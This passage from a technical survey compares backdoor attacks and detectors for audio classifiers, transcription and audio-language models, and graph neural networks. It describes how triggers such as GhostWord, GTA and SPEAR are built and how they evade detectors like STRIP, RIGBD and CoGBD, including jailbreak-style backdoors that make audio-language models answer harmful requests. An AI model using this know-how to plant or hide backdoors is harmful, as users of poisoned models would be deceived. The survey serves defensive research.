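The scores from the distortions may have a different explanation from the one Wang and colleagues give. If triggers are fragile, a triggered recording should change its label more often than a clean one. But the one-class detector they describe would not flag such a recording. It is a linear support vector machine, which computes a weighted sum of the 11 answers and treats low sums as abnormal. When it trains on lists of zeros and ones, none of the weights can be negative, so extra label changes cannot lower the sum and make a recording look more suspicious.

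The good results imply that labels changed less often for triggered recordings than for clean ones, unless the researchers transformed the answers or reversed the score. Their explanation of TeCo's scores supports this, since they suggest that its corruptions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers.

In *GDBack*, moderate echo reduced the network's accuracy on clean recordings from 98.9% to 55.3%, but the trigger still worked 89.6% of the time. When the sampling rate was reduced to 8,000 measurements per second, accuracy was 10.3% and the trigger worked 91.8% of the time. Background speech had a similar effect. These results suggest that STEP might catch this trigger, although nobody has tested this.

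The question matters if an attacker knows about STEP. Wang and colleagues argue that evading both halves would be difficult, because a trigger that survives distortion would probably also dominate a mixture. But if both halves really detect unusual stability, an attacker could evade both with a trigger weak enough to respond to disturbance as ordinary speech does. Wang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

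### What is specific to audio

Little in STEP is specific to audio. The mixing comes from STRIP, TeCo had already used distortions on images, and counting label changes works for any classifier. The exception is the list of distortions, which includes room echo and speed changes. An image version could use blur, compression and lighting changes instead.

A graph version would be harder to build. Renumbering a graph's nodes would preserve its meaning but could never change the label the network assigns, so it wouldn't test the network. Removing an edge would, but it may turn a molecule into a different compound.

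Xin and Lv make a smaller change to STRIP, to deal with differences in loudness. Their version adjusts each added sound so that it has one tenth of the recording's energy, and a loud recording can't drown it out. With 1% false positives, it missed at most 1.5% of triggered recordings on convolutional networks, but between 2.9% and 16.1% on recurrent ones. Environmental sounds were the hardest to catch on the recurrent networks. There are no scores for unmodified STRIP on the same recordings, so the benefit of the adjustment is unknown. (The "ultrasonic" trigger in these tests was a 6 kHz tone, which people can hear.)

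After detection, the system tries to remove the trigger so that the user doesn't have to repeat the command. A second network learns which parts of the spectrogram to silence. This cut every attack's success rate to below 10%, and the recogniser then got 61% to 95% of the cleaned recordings right. The results were worst when the trigger was random noise, which overlaps with speech at many frequencies. Training the second network requires a clean counterpart for each triggered recording, and a user may struggle to find one without knowing what the speaker said.

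### Transcription and audio-language models

STEP only works on models that output a single label, so it can't yet check a model that outputs a sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much the transcript changes instead.

In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) come closest to an outside comparison of image-derived and speech-specific defences on such models. They had no detector to promote, but they designed the attack, so they had some reason to want the defences to fail. Their trigger is a faint noise, about 0.4 seconds long, placed under one word. It makes the model write a different word, such as "allowed" instead of "denied", and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. The attack's average success rate was 89.3% across four models and two languages.

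Two simple speech-specific checks worked well against an older attack, in which a ringtone at the start of the recording causes the model to replace the whole transcript. On a small Whisper model, removing the parts without speech cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 2.5%, and deleting training examples with frequently repeated transcripts cut it to zero. Neither check had much effect on the one-word trigger, which sits inside the speech and produces varied transcripts.

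The adapted image detectors did no better against it. To test Neural Cleanse, Nafez and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would turn a spoken word into each of 20,000 English words. They counted the backdoor as detected if the attacker's word ranked among the four easiest, which it never did. But it appeared in the top 200, and once in 29th place. A randomly chosen word would make the top 200 one time in 100, so the search had picked up some trace of the backdoor. A defender could repeat the search on many recordings and look for words that always rank high, although some harmless words may do so too.

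To test STRIP, they added noise to one word at a time and measured how much the transcribed word varied. The average entropy was 0.92 for words with the trigger and 0.99 for words without it, too close to be useful. The trigger has less than 1% of the energy of the speech around it, so the added noise may have masked it. This test used only 30 triggered recordings, and the Neural Cleanse test used ten.

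Audio-language models take in speech and respond much as a chatbot does. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted backdoors that made three of these models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Changes in emotion or speed triggered the backdoors more than 95% of the time with 3% of the training data poisoned, and background noise triggered them 88.7% of the time on average. Changes in volume had little effect, perhaps because these models also adjust for loudness. No detector designed for audio-language models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

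### The hardest audio triggers

Musical effects, altered pitch and room echo are harder to detect than added sounds, but STEP still catches more than nine in ten at its balanced threshold. Results are worse for triggers that do not dominate the network's answer, such as the one-word noise in *GhostWord*. *DRL-CLBA* (2026), a clean-label attack on speech classifiers, also evades STRIP.

A person's natural voice may be the hardest trigger to detect, because the recording contains nothing unusual. Calibrating a detector on the user's supposedly clean recordings could make detection even harder. If the attacker's target is the device's owner, those recordings will probably be in the owner's voice, and the detector would learn the backdoor's behaviour as normal.

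*You Are the Trigger* tests defences that try to disable the backdoor instead of detecting it. Disguising the speaker's voice reduced the attack's success rate to 13% or less for two actors on two models, but the rate rose again to between 53% and 99% when the attacker included disguised recordings in the training data. Further training on clean speech nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, but not always in Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio-language model. After training on one collection of clean speech, the success rate for one actor fell only from 50.9% to 45.7%. A user who suspects a backdoor could run the same recording through another supplier's transcription model and compare the results, which would expose a false sentence even though the voice shows no sign of the backdoor.

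## Subgraph triggers and detectors built for graphs

STEP would need little more than a new list of distortions to work on images, but most graph detectors can only be used on graphs, because they delete edges or compare a node with its neighbours. Some stop nearly every attack of the kind they were designed for, but fail almost completely when the attacker hides the trigger in the node features and leaves the edges unchanged.

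### The fixed subgraph

The simplest graph trigger is the random subgraph that Zhang and colleagues insert into every graph, and the network doesn't need to learn its exact shape. On the Twitter accounts, one fixed subgraph worked on 82% of graphs. When the researchers instead drew a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every graph, the attack still worked on 81%. They suspect that the random subgraphs are similar enough for the network to treat them as one trigger. A detector that searches for an exact repeated pattern could therefore miss the attack.

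On Twitter, the trigger's position mattered much more than its shape. The attack worked on 82% of graphs when it rewired randomly chosen nodes, but on only 28% when it rewired the most densely connected ones. The trigger had a density of 0.8, so it probably changed little in a region that was already dense.

These success rates also need a baseline, because rewiring a graph can change a network's prediction even without a backdoor. The table shows the percentage of graphs from other classes that the network assigned to the target class.

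| Network and input | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, no trigger | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| Clean network, trigger inserted | 51 | 24 | 52 |
| Backdoored network, trigger inserted | 78 | 82 | 75 |

On COLLAB, a network trained without the trigger assigns about half of the graphs containing it to the target class. That class has the most training graphs, and Zhang and colleagues think the network tends to choose it when it misclassifies a graph. The backdoor raises the share of triggered graphs assigned to the target class by 23 percentage points on COLLAB, compared with 58 on Twitter.

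Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that searches each graph for an unusually dense part. Even when given the trigger's size, the search found the trigger in only 13% of Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter graphs and 2% of COLLAB graphs. Deleting the edges of whatever it found lowered accuracy by 11 to 17 points, and the attack still worked at least 71% of the time.

### GTA, a trigger for each graph

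Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, introduced GTA, the attack that Rajabi and colleagues later used to test MDTD. It computes a new trigger for each graph, and the trigger includes node features as well as edges. With a trigger of three nodes, it works as follows:

1. It picks three nodes of the victim graph and encodes each one as a vector that reflects the node's features and surroundings.
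2. It joins two of the nodes if a learned measure of similarity between their vectors is at least 0.5.
3. A small network turns each vector into new features for its node.
4. It finds the three nodes in the graph whose edges need the fewest changes to match this trigger, and puts the trigger there.

The best trigger depends on where it goes and the best place depends on the trigger, so GTA repeats these steps a few times.

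The attacker trains the trigger generator and the backdoored network in turn, using two losses. Let f(G) be the vector that the backdoored network computes for a graph G, f₀(G) the vector from the original clean network, and G + t the graph with its trigger. Then

attack loss = average distance between f(G + t) and f(G′)

retention loss = average distance between f(G) and f₀(G)

where G′ is a graph from the target class. A low attack loss means that triggered graphs look like members of the target class, and a low retention loss means that clean graphs look the same as before. Neither loss involves the final classifier. The attacker can therefore publish the network and let victims add classifiers of their own.

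Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two attacks that use the same trigger for every graph. One inserts a complete subgraph whose nodes all have the same features, and the other optimises the trigger's edges and features. They applied all three to a network that other researchers had trained on 456,000 molecules, then adapted it to recognise toxic compounds. The complete subgraph worked on 83.5% of molecules, the optimised trigger on 86.0% and GTA on 96.4%. None of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points.

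GTA can also work by changing only edges. In a test on Android apps, represented as graphs of function calls, this version succeeded 97.2% of the time. The rate was 94.3% when the researchers had to turn each altered graph back into a working app, which they did by adding calls that have no effect. The collection had only 211 apps, but the result is relevant to MDTD because MDTD's search changes only node features.

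These attacks target networks that give one label to a whole graph. GTA can also attack networks that label every node in a single large graph, such as a graph of Facebook pages. After K rounds of message passing, a trigger can influence any node within K steps of it, and GTA is designed to move all of those nodes into the target class. It succeeded for 89.7% of the affected nodes in a graph of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% in the Facebook graph, compared with 68.6% and 59.6% for the better of the two fixed triggers.

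In whole-graph classification, a detector can examine one molecule at a time and compare it with clean molecules. In node classification, it has to find the suspicious places within a single graph, where the inputs overlap because each node is part of its neighbours' surroundings.

### Neural Cleanse rebuilt for graphs

Xi and colleagues also ran a direct test of whether an image detector can transfer to graphs. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers and measures them by the size of a mask. Graphs have no fixed grid on which to place one, so the researchers measured the distance between two subgraphs instead. If the search replaces nodes u₁ to uₙ with trigger nodes v₁ to vₙ, the cost is

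Δ = ‖x(v₁) − x(u₁)‖ + … + ‖x(vₙ) − x(uₙ)‖

where x(v) lists the node's features and its connections, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. For each class, the search looks for the trigger that moves the other graphs into that class at the lowest total cost.

They ran the search on the toxicity networks, with 100 molecules from each of the two classes. The original outlier test can't work with two classes, so they compared how hard each class was to reach using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be lower than another. The hypothesis was that the attacker's target class is easier to reach, and a small p-value counts against it.

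They also tried three definitions of a trigger, which gave the search increasing freedom to adapt to each graph.

| What the search may adapt to each graph | Clean network | Complete subgraph | Optimised fixed trigger | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Features | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Features and edges | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

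For the two fixed triggers, every p-value is at least 0.08, so the results are compatible with a shortcut into the target class. For both GTA and the clean network, every p-value is below 0.001. The rebuilt detector therefore distinguished the fixed triggers from a clean network but could not do so for GTA.

Xi and colleagues attribute this to GTA adapting its triggers to each graph. When the trigger is fixed, the search can find one small change that moves every graph into the target class, but GTA may give each graph its own shortcut, so no single change has to work for all of them.

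This explains the first row well, but it doesn't fully explain the last row, because there the search could design a separate trigger for each graph, as GTA does. The values in the table fell for every network, including the clean one, as the constraints on the search loosened. This is probably because even clean networks have weak spots near most inputs. A search that treats each graph separately will find those weak spots as well as any planted shortcut, so the target class no longer stands out.

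GTA's printed training procedure updates the network's weights using only the retention loss, which is already zero for the original clean network. If the attacker started from that network and followed the formulas exactly, the weights would never change. GTA would then be fooling a clean network, and a model-level detector would have nothing to find. However, Xi and colleagues also describe retraining the network on the current trigger from time to time, so the formulas may be incomplete. Inserting GTA's triggers into graphs and giving them to a clean network, as Zhang and colleagues did with their own triggers, would show whether GTA needs a backdoored network.

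Even the success on fixed triggers is less useful than it looks, because Xi and colleagues knew which class the attacker had chosen, while a defender would have to test both. In the clean network, the evidence against class 1 needing smaller input changes is so strong that class 0 must have needed smaller ones over at least part of the range. A defender could easily mistake this natural difference for a backdoor aimed at class 0. To avoid that, the defender would need clean networks for comparison, which Neural Cleanse was meant to do without.

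### Outvoting the trigger

Randomized smoothing carries over to graphs more easily, because a defender can delete edges at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. It tries to make the network give the right answer despite the trigger, rather than flag suspicious graphs. Zhang and colleagues make 100 copies of each incoming graph. In each copy, they leave a random 10% of node pairs unchanged and delete any edges between the other pairs. The network labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

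They can guarantee that a trigger of T nodes won't change the winning label if

C(P − T(T−1)/2, z) / C(P, z) > 1.5 − p

Here P is the number of node pairs in the graph, z is the number left alone, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and p is a lower bound on the winning label's probability. The left side is the chance that a copy contains none of the pairs the trigger could have changed. When 10% of pairs are left alone, this chance is about 73% for a trigger of three nodes and 53% for four.

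The guarantee is weak. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, p is only about 0.933 at the 99.9% confidence that Zhang and colleagues require, so the left side has to exceed 57%. Their settings can therefore never certify protection against triggers of more than three nodes, but their standard trigger on Twitter has 13.

Smoothing sometimes did much better than its guarantee. Against the 13-node trigger, it lowered the attack success rate by 39 percentage points and accuracy by only 2. But when the trigger grew to 30% of the average graph, about 19 nodes, smoothing lowered the attack success rate by less than one point.

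The results also depended on training the network on thinned-out graphs. This step raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean Twitter graphs from 48% to 71% and lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 35%.

The same omission may explain a worse result from Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023), in *PoisonedGNN*. They attacked networks that inspect chip designs for hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip, not neural network backdoors. The attacker wants an infected design to pass as harmless. As a defence, the researchers ran their already trained networks on 20 small pieces of each design and took a vote of the predictions. Accuracy on clean inputs (designs without the backdoor trigger) fell from 80% to 20% on two datasets and from 87.5% to 12.5% on a third, while the attack still worked every time.

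This 100% arose because the network classified every design as harmless, which is the answer the attacker wants. It did so because most pieces did not contain the hardware trojan, so the result is not evidence that the trigger survived. The test sets were also tiny, with five designs in two of them and eight in the third, so each of the low accuracies corresponds to a single correct answer. The experiment shows that cutting a graph into pieces can destroy the information a network needs for its ordinary task. That risk is much smaller for a photograph of a frog, which is usually still recognizable with some pixels missing.

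Xi and colleagues tried a version that deletes some nodes and blanks some of the remaining features. Deleting more made GTA less successful but also lowered accuracy on clean graphs, and they concluded that the defence may not be viable. They did not try STRIP, because they saw no meaningful way to mix two graphs.

A simpler defence for chip designs relies on knowing what the graph represents. The trigger in *PoisonedGNN* is a chain of inversions that cancel each other out, so the circuit works as before. Standard design software removes such redundant parts, and Alrahis and colleagues found that it produced identical circuits from designs with and without the trigger. Running the software before the network inspects a design would therefore remove the trigger. An attacker might get around this by using conditional statements that the software keeps, but the researchers leave that possibility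 to future work.

### Explanations and unlike neighbours

Explanation tools estimate how much each part of a graph contributes to a network's output, so a trigger that overrides the rest of the graph should stand out. Jiang and Li's 2022 detector scores graphs with such a tool. According to Yang and colleagues, it sets its threshold from trusted clean graphs and cuts out the suspicious part of any graph it flags. A 2024 method by Downer and others combines several signs, including the network's confidence, how well connected the graph is and how much the number of edges per node varies.

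Attackers use explanation tools too. One attack puts its trigger on the nodes that matter least to the network's original answer, to disturb normal learning as little as possible. Another changes the explanation itself so that the altered graph's new label seems reasonable. High explanation scores may therefore help detect careless attackers more than careful ones.

Other detectors compare nodes with their neighbours. In most real graphs, connected nodes tend to be similar. For example, scientific papers usually cite papers on related subjects. GTA's trigger nodes often differ sharply from the nodes they attach to, so a defence called Prune deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. Prune's designers also developed an attack, UGBA, that evades it by making the trigger nodes resemble their neighbours.

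A second defence detects outliers by training a network to compress and rebuild the features of ordinary nodes, then removes the nodes that the network rebuilds badly. This catches UGBA, whose trigger nodes resemble their neighbours but are unusual in the graph as a whole. The defence's designers likewise published an attack that defeats it, DPGBA, which trains its trigger nodes to look like ordinary ones.

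### RIGBD, which deletes edges and watches the answer

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents RIGBD, a detector designed not to depend on what trigger nodes look like. (This is a different group from the one behind the fixed subgraph.) RIGBD works on networks that label nodes, and it searches the training graph for poisoned nodes before anyone uses the network. In the attacks it addresses, one or more edges connect each poisoned node to a small trigger. Deleting those edges removes the trigger's influence, so the network's prediction for the node should change sharply.

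RIGBD deletes each edge in the graph with probability 0.5 and repeats this 20 times. A trigger connected to a node by one edge should be cut off from the node in about 10 of the 20 rounds, and a trigger connected by two edges in about 5. Deleting one edge at a time is slow on large graphs, and it fails when there are two connecting edges, because the trigger stays attached whichever one the defender deletes.

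The score for node i is

s(i) = Σ KL(p_i, p_i^k)

where p_i is the network's prediction on the full graph, p_i^k is its prediction in round k, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Poisoned nodes should have high scores.

A clean node also loses about half its neighbours in each round, but those that remain are usually of the same kind, so their average features stay roughly the same. RIGBD leaves out each node's own features when it combines its neighbours' features, because deleting edges would otherwise give the node's own features more weight, which could by itself change a clean node's prediction and raise its score. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the features, random deletion doesn't change the expected result of one such step for a clean node. The actual result varies less for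 nodes that keep more neighbours.

RIGBD flags a node if its prediction changes when edges are deleted, because deleting an edge can remove the trigger. This is the opposite of STRIP, which flags inputs whose predictions stay stable when disturbed. A general rule that flags stable predictions would therefore miss the nodes that RIGBD catches.

To set the threshold, RIGBD ranks the nodes by score and takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class. It then goes down the list until it reaches two nodes in a row with other labels, and flags every node above them. Unusually, this needs no clean examples. But the rule always picks a target class and flags at least one node, so it can't classify a training graph as clean.

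In OGB-arxiv, a graph of scientific papers with 565 poisoned nodes, RIGBD found 84.9% of the poisoned nodes when the attack was GTA, 95.6% when it was UGBA and 90.5% when it was DPGBA. Between 90% and 96% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

### From finding poison to removing the backdoor

Some triggers work even on a network trained without poisoned nodes, so deleting those nodes would not be enough. DPGBA's trigger nodes can resemble the usual neighbours of the target class. On Cora, a smaller graph of papers with seven classes, they worked on 34.7% of nodes in an unpoisoned network, compared with 14.3% by chance.

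RIGBD therefore trains a new network to lower its confidence in the target class for the flagged nodes, while learning the other nodes' labels as usual. This makes up for many missed detections. With only two rounds and a 10% chance of deleting each edge, RIGBD found 17.4% of DPGBA's poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. After the new training, the attack still worked only 1.86% of the time, compared with about 80% when the researchers just removed the nodes they had found. A low attack success rate after the defence is weak evidence that detection was accurate.

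The next table gives the range of attack success rates, in percent, that Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured over six graphs after each defence. ABL is a method from image research for training a clean network on poisoned data.

| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75–100 | 93–100 | 91–100 |
| Prune (unlike neighbours) | 0–28 | 91–99 | 89–95 |
| Outlier removal | 0–2 | 0–2 | 90–99 |
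| Randomized smoothing | 42–58 | 21–54 | 28–51 |
| ABL (from images) | 11–20 | 12–34 | 11–87 |
| RIGBD | 0–0.3 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.3 |

Prune and outlier removal each work except against attacks designed to evade them. Randomized smoothing has some effect on every attack but stops none reliably, and it lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. RIGBD stopped all three attacks and never lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

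ABL was designed for images, yet it weakened every attack and did better than Prune against UGBA and DPGBA. An image method can therefore beat a graph method that relies on the wrong property of the trigger. But ABL's results varied widely from one graph to another, and attacks succeeded less often against RIGBD in every test.

### SPEAR leaves the edges alone

RIGBD depends on an edge that connects the node to the trigger. SPEAR, a 2025 attack, has no such edge. It changes some of a node's own features and leaves every connection unchanged. In the tests in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SPEAR changed five of the 128 features on OGB-arxiv and about 2% of the features on the other graphs.

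SPEAR worked on 96.6% of nodes on OGB-arxiv, both without a defence and after RIGBD. On three other graphs, it worked on 62% to 100% of nodes after RIGBD. When Pan and colleagues deleted edges around the poisoned nodes, the predictions varied no more than they did for clean nodes. RIGBD's scoring makes the attack even harder to detect because it leaves out each node's own features, where SPEAR puts its trigger. The features can still have an indirect effect through the node's neighbours, but apparently not enough to reveal the attack.

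These tests used the same kind of data, network design and task as the tests where RIGBD did well, so a detector can fail to transfer from one trigger to another even within one kind of data. Older graph defences didn't stop SPEAR either. It still worked on at least 95% of nodes after Prune and on 73% to 99% after outlier removal.

### A defence for both kinds of trigger

Pan and colleagues look for a property that both kinds of attack share. They measure how similar a node's features are to the combined features of its neighbours, and call this feature-based homophily. A trigger subgraph changes the neighbours and SPEAR changes the node, so either attack may reduce the similarity.

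Every attack they tested reduced the similarity on average, but by very different amounts. On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR. On Flickr, a graph of photographs, the averages were 0.320 and 0.310, a difference so small that it could hardly identify individual poisoned nodes.

Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that every effective attack lowers the average similarity, but it assumes most of what it is meant to show. It assumes that attaching a trigger subgraph makes a node less similar to its neighbours on average. For feature attacks, it assumes that the change needed to reach the target class conflicts with the neighbours' features, but an attacker may be able to find changes that don't.

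Their defence, CoGBD, doesn't rely on similarity alone. It trains a network to rebuild each node's features x and its neighbours' combined features m. If the rebuilt versions are x̂ and m̂, the node's error is

e = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · ‖m − m̂‖² + β · ‖x − m̂‖²

where α and β set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term is large for unusual nodes, the second for unusual neighbourhoods, and the third for nodes that don't fit their neighbourhood. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of flagged nodes that have no training label, since these may belong to a trigger, and trains the final network to be less confident in the given labels of the others.

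The table gives the attack success rates that Pan and colleagues measured, as ranges over four graphs.

| Attack | No defence | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 93–100 | 0–10 | 0–1 |
| UGBA | 99–100 | 0–13 | 0–3 |
| DPGBA | 97–100 | 0–12 | 0–0.1 |
| SPEAR | 93–100 | 62–100 | 0–7 |

CoGBD stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most one point. On OGB-arxiv, it found every node poisoned by GTA or SPEAR, 91% of those poisoned by UGBA and 86% of those poisoned by DPGBA.

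It also flags many clean nodes. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so the flagged 3% is about 4,060. SPEAR poisoned only 565 nodes, so at least 86% of those flagged were clean. CoGBD limits the damage by giving doubtful nodes less influence on training, and without these weights accuracy fell by two to five points. The printed formula for the weights seems to have a sign error, because it gives the lowest suspicion to the nodes with the largest errors. So many false positives may be acceptable when cleaning a training set, but someone investigating the flagged nodes would spend most of their time on clean ones.

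Removing parts of the error formula shows that no single property catches all the attacks. Without the first term, UGBA worked 56% of the time on OGB-arxiv, while the other three attacks still failed. Without the second, UGBA worked 43% of the time and DPGBA 78%. Without the third, which measures the mismatch between a node and its neighbours, DPGBA worked 79% of the time, but SPEAR still never worked. CoGBD detects both kinds of trigger mainly because it combines several tests. The shared property that motivated it isn't needed to catch SPEAR on this graph.

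### How far the two sets of tests agree

Pan and colleagues repeated several of the earlier tests and sometimes got very different results. Outlier removal reduced GTA's success rate on Cora to 0.04% in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, but only to 59.6% in those by Pan and colleagues. With Prune as the defence, DPGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv was 90.5% in the earlier tests and 0.2% in the later ones. Both groups used the same number of poisoned nodes and the same trigger size, so other settings of the attacks or defences probably caused the differences.

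These disagreements are as large as many of the differences between detectors, so the exact rankings are not very reliable. RIGBD's failure against SPEAR is more convincing than any one of these figures because it appeared on all four graphs and follows from how RIGBD works.

CoGBD's results come only from its designers, and only from networks that label nodes. They don't cover triggers in whole graphs, such as the molecules on which MDTD did well. All four attacks predate CoGBD, so none was designed to evade it. UGBA comes closest, since it makes trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to. On OGB-arxiv, its trigger nodes had an average similarity of 0.80 to their neighbours, against 0.83 for clean nodes. UGBA was also the attack that CoGBD stopped least completely on that graph, with a remaining success rate of 2.9%. An attacker who applied the same idea to SPEAR would choose feature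 changes that suit each node's neighbours, which might weaken the trigger.
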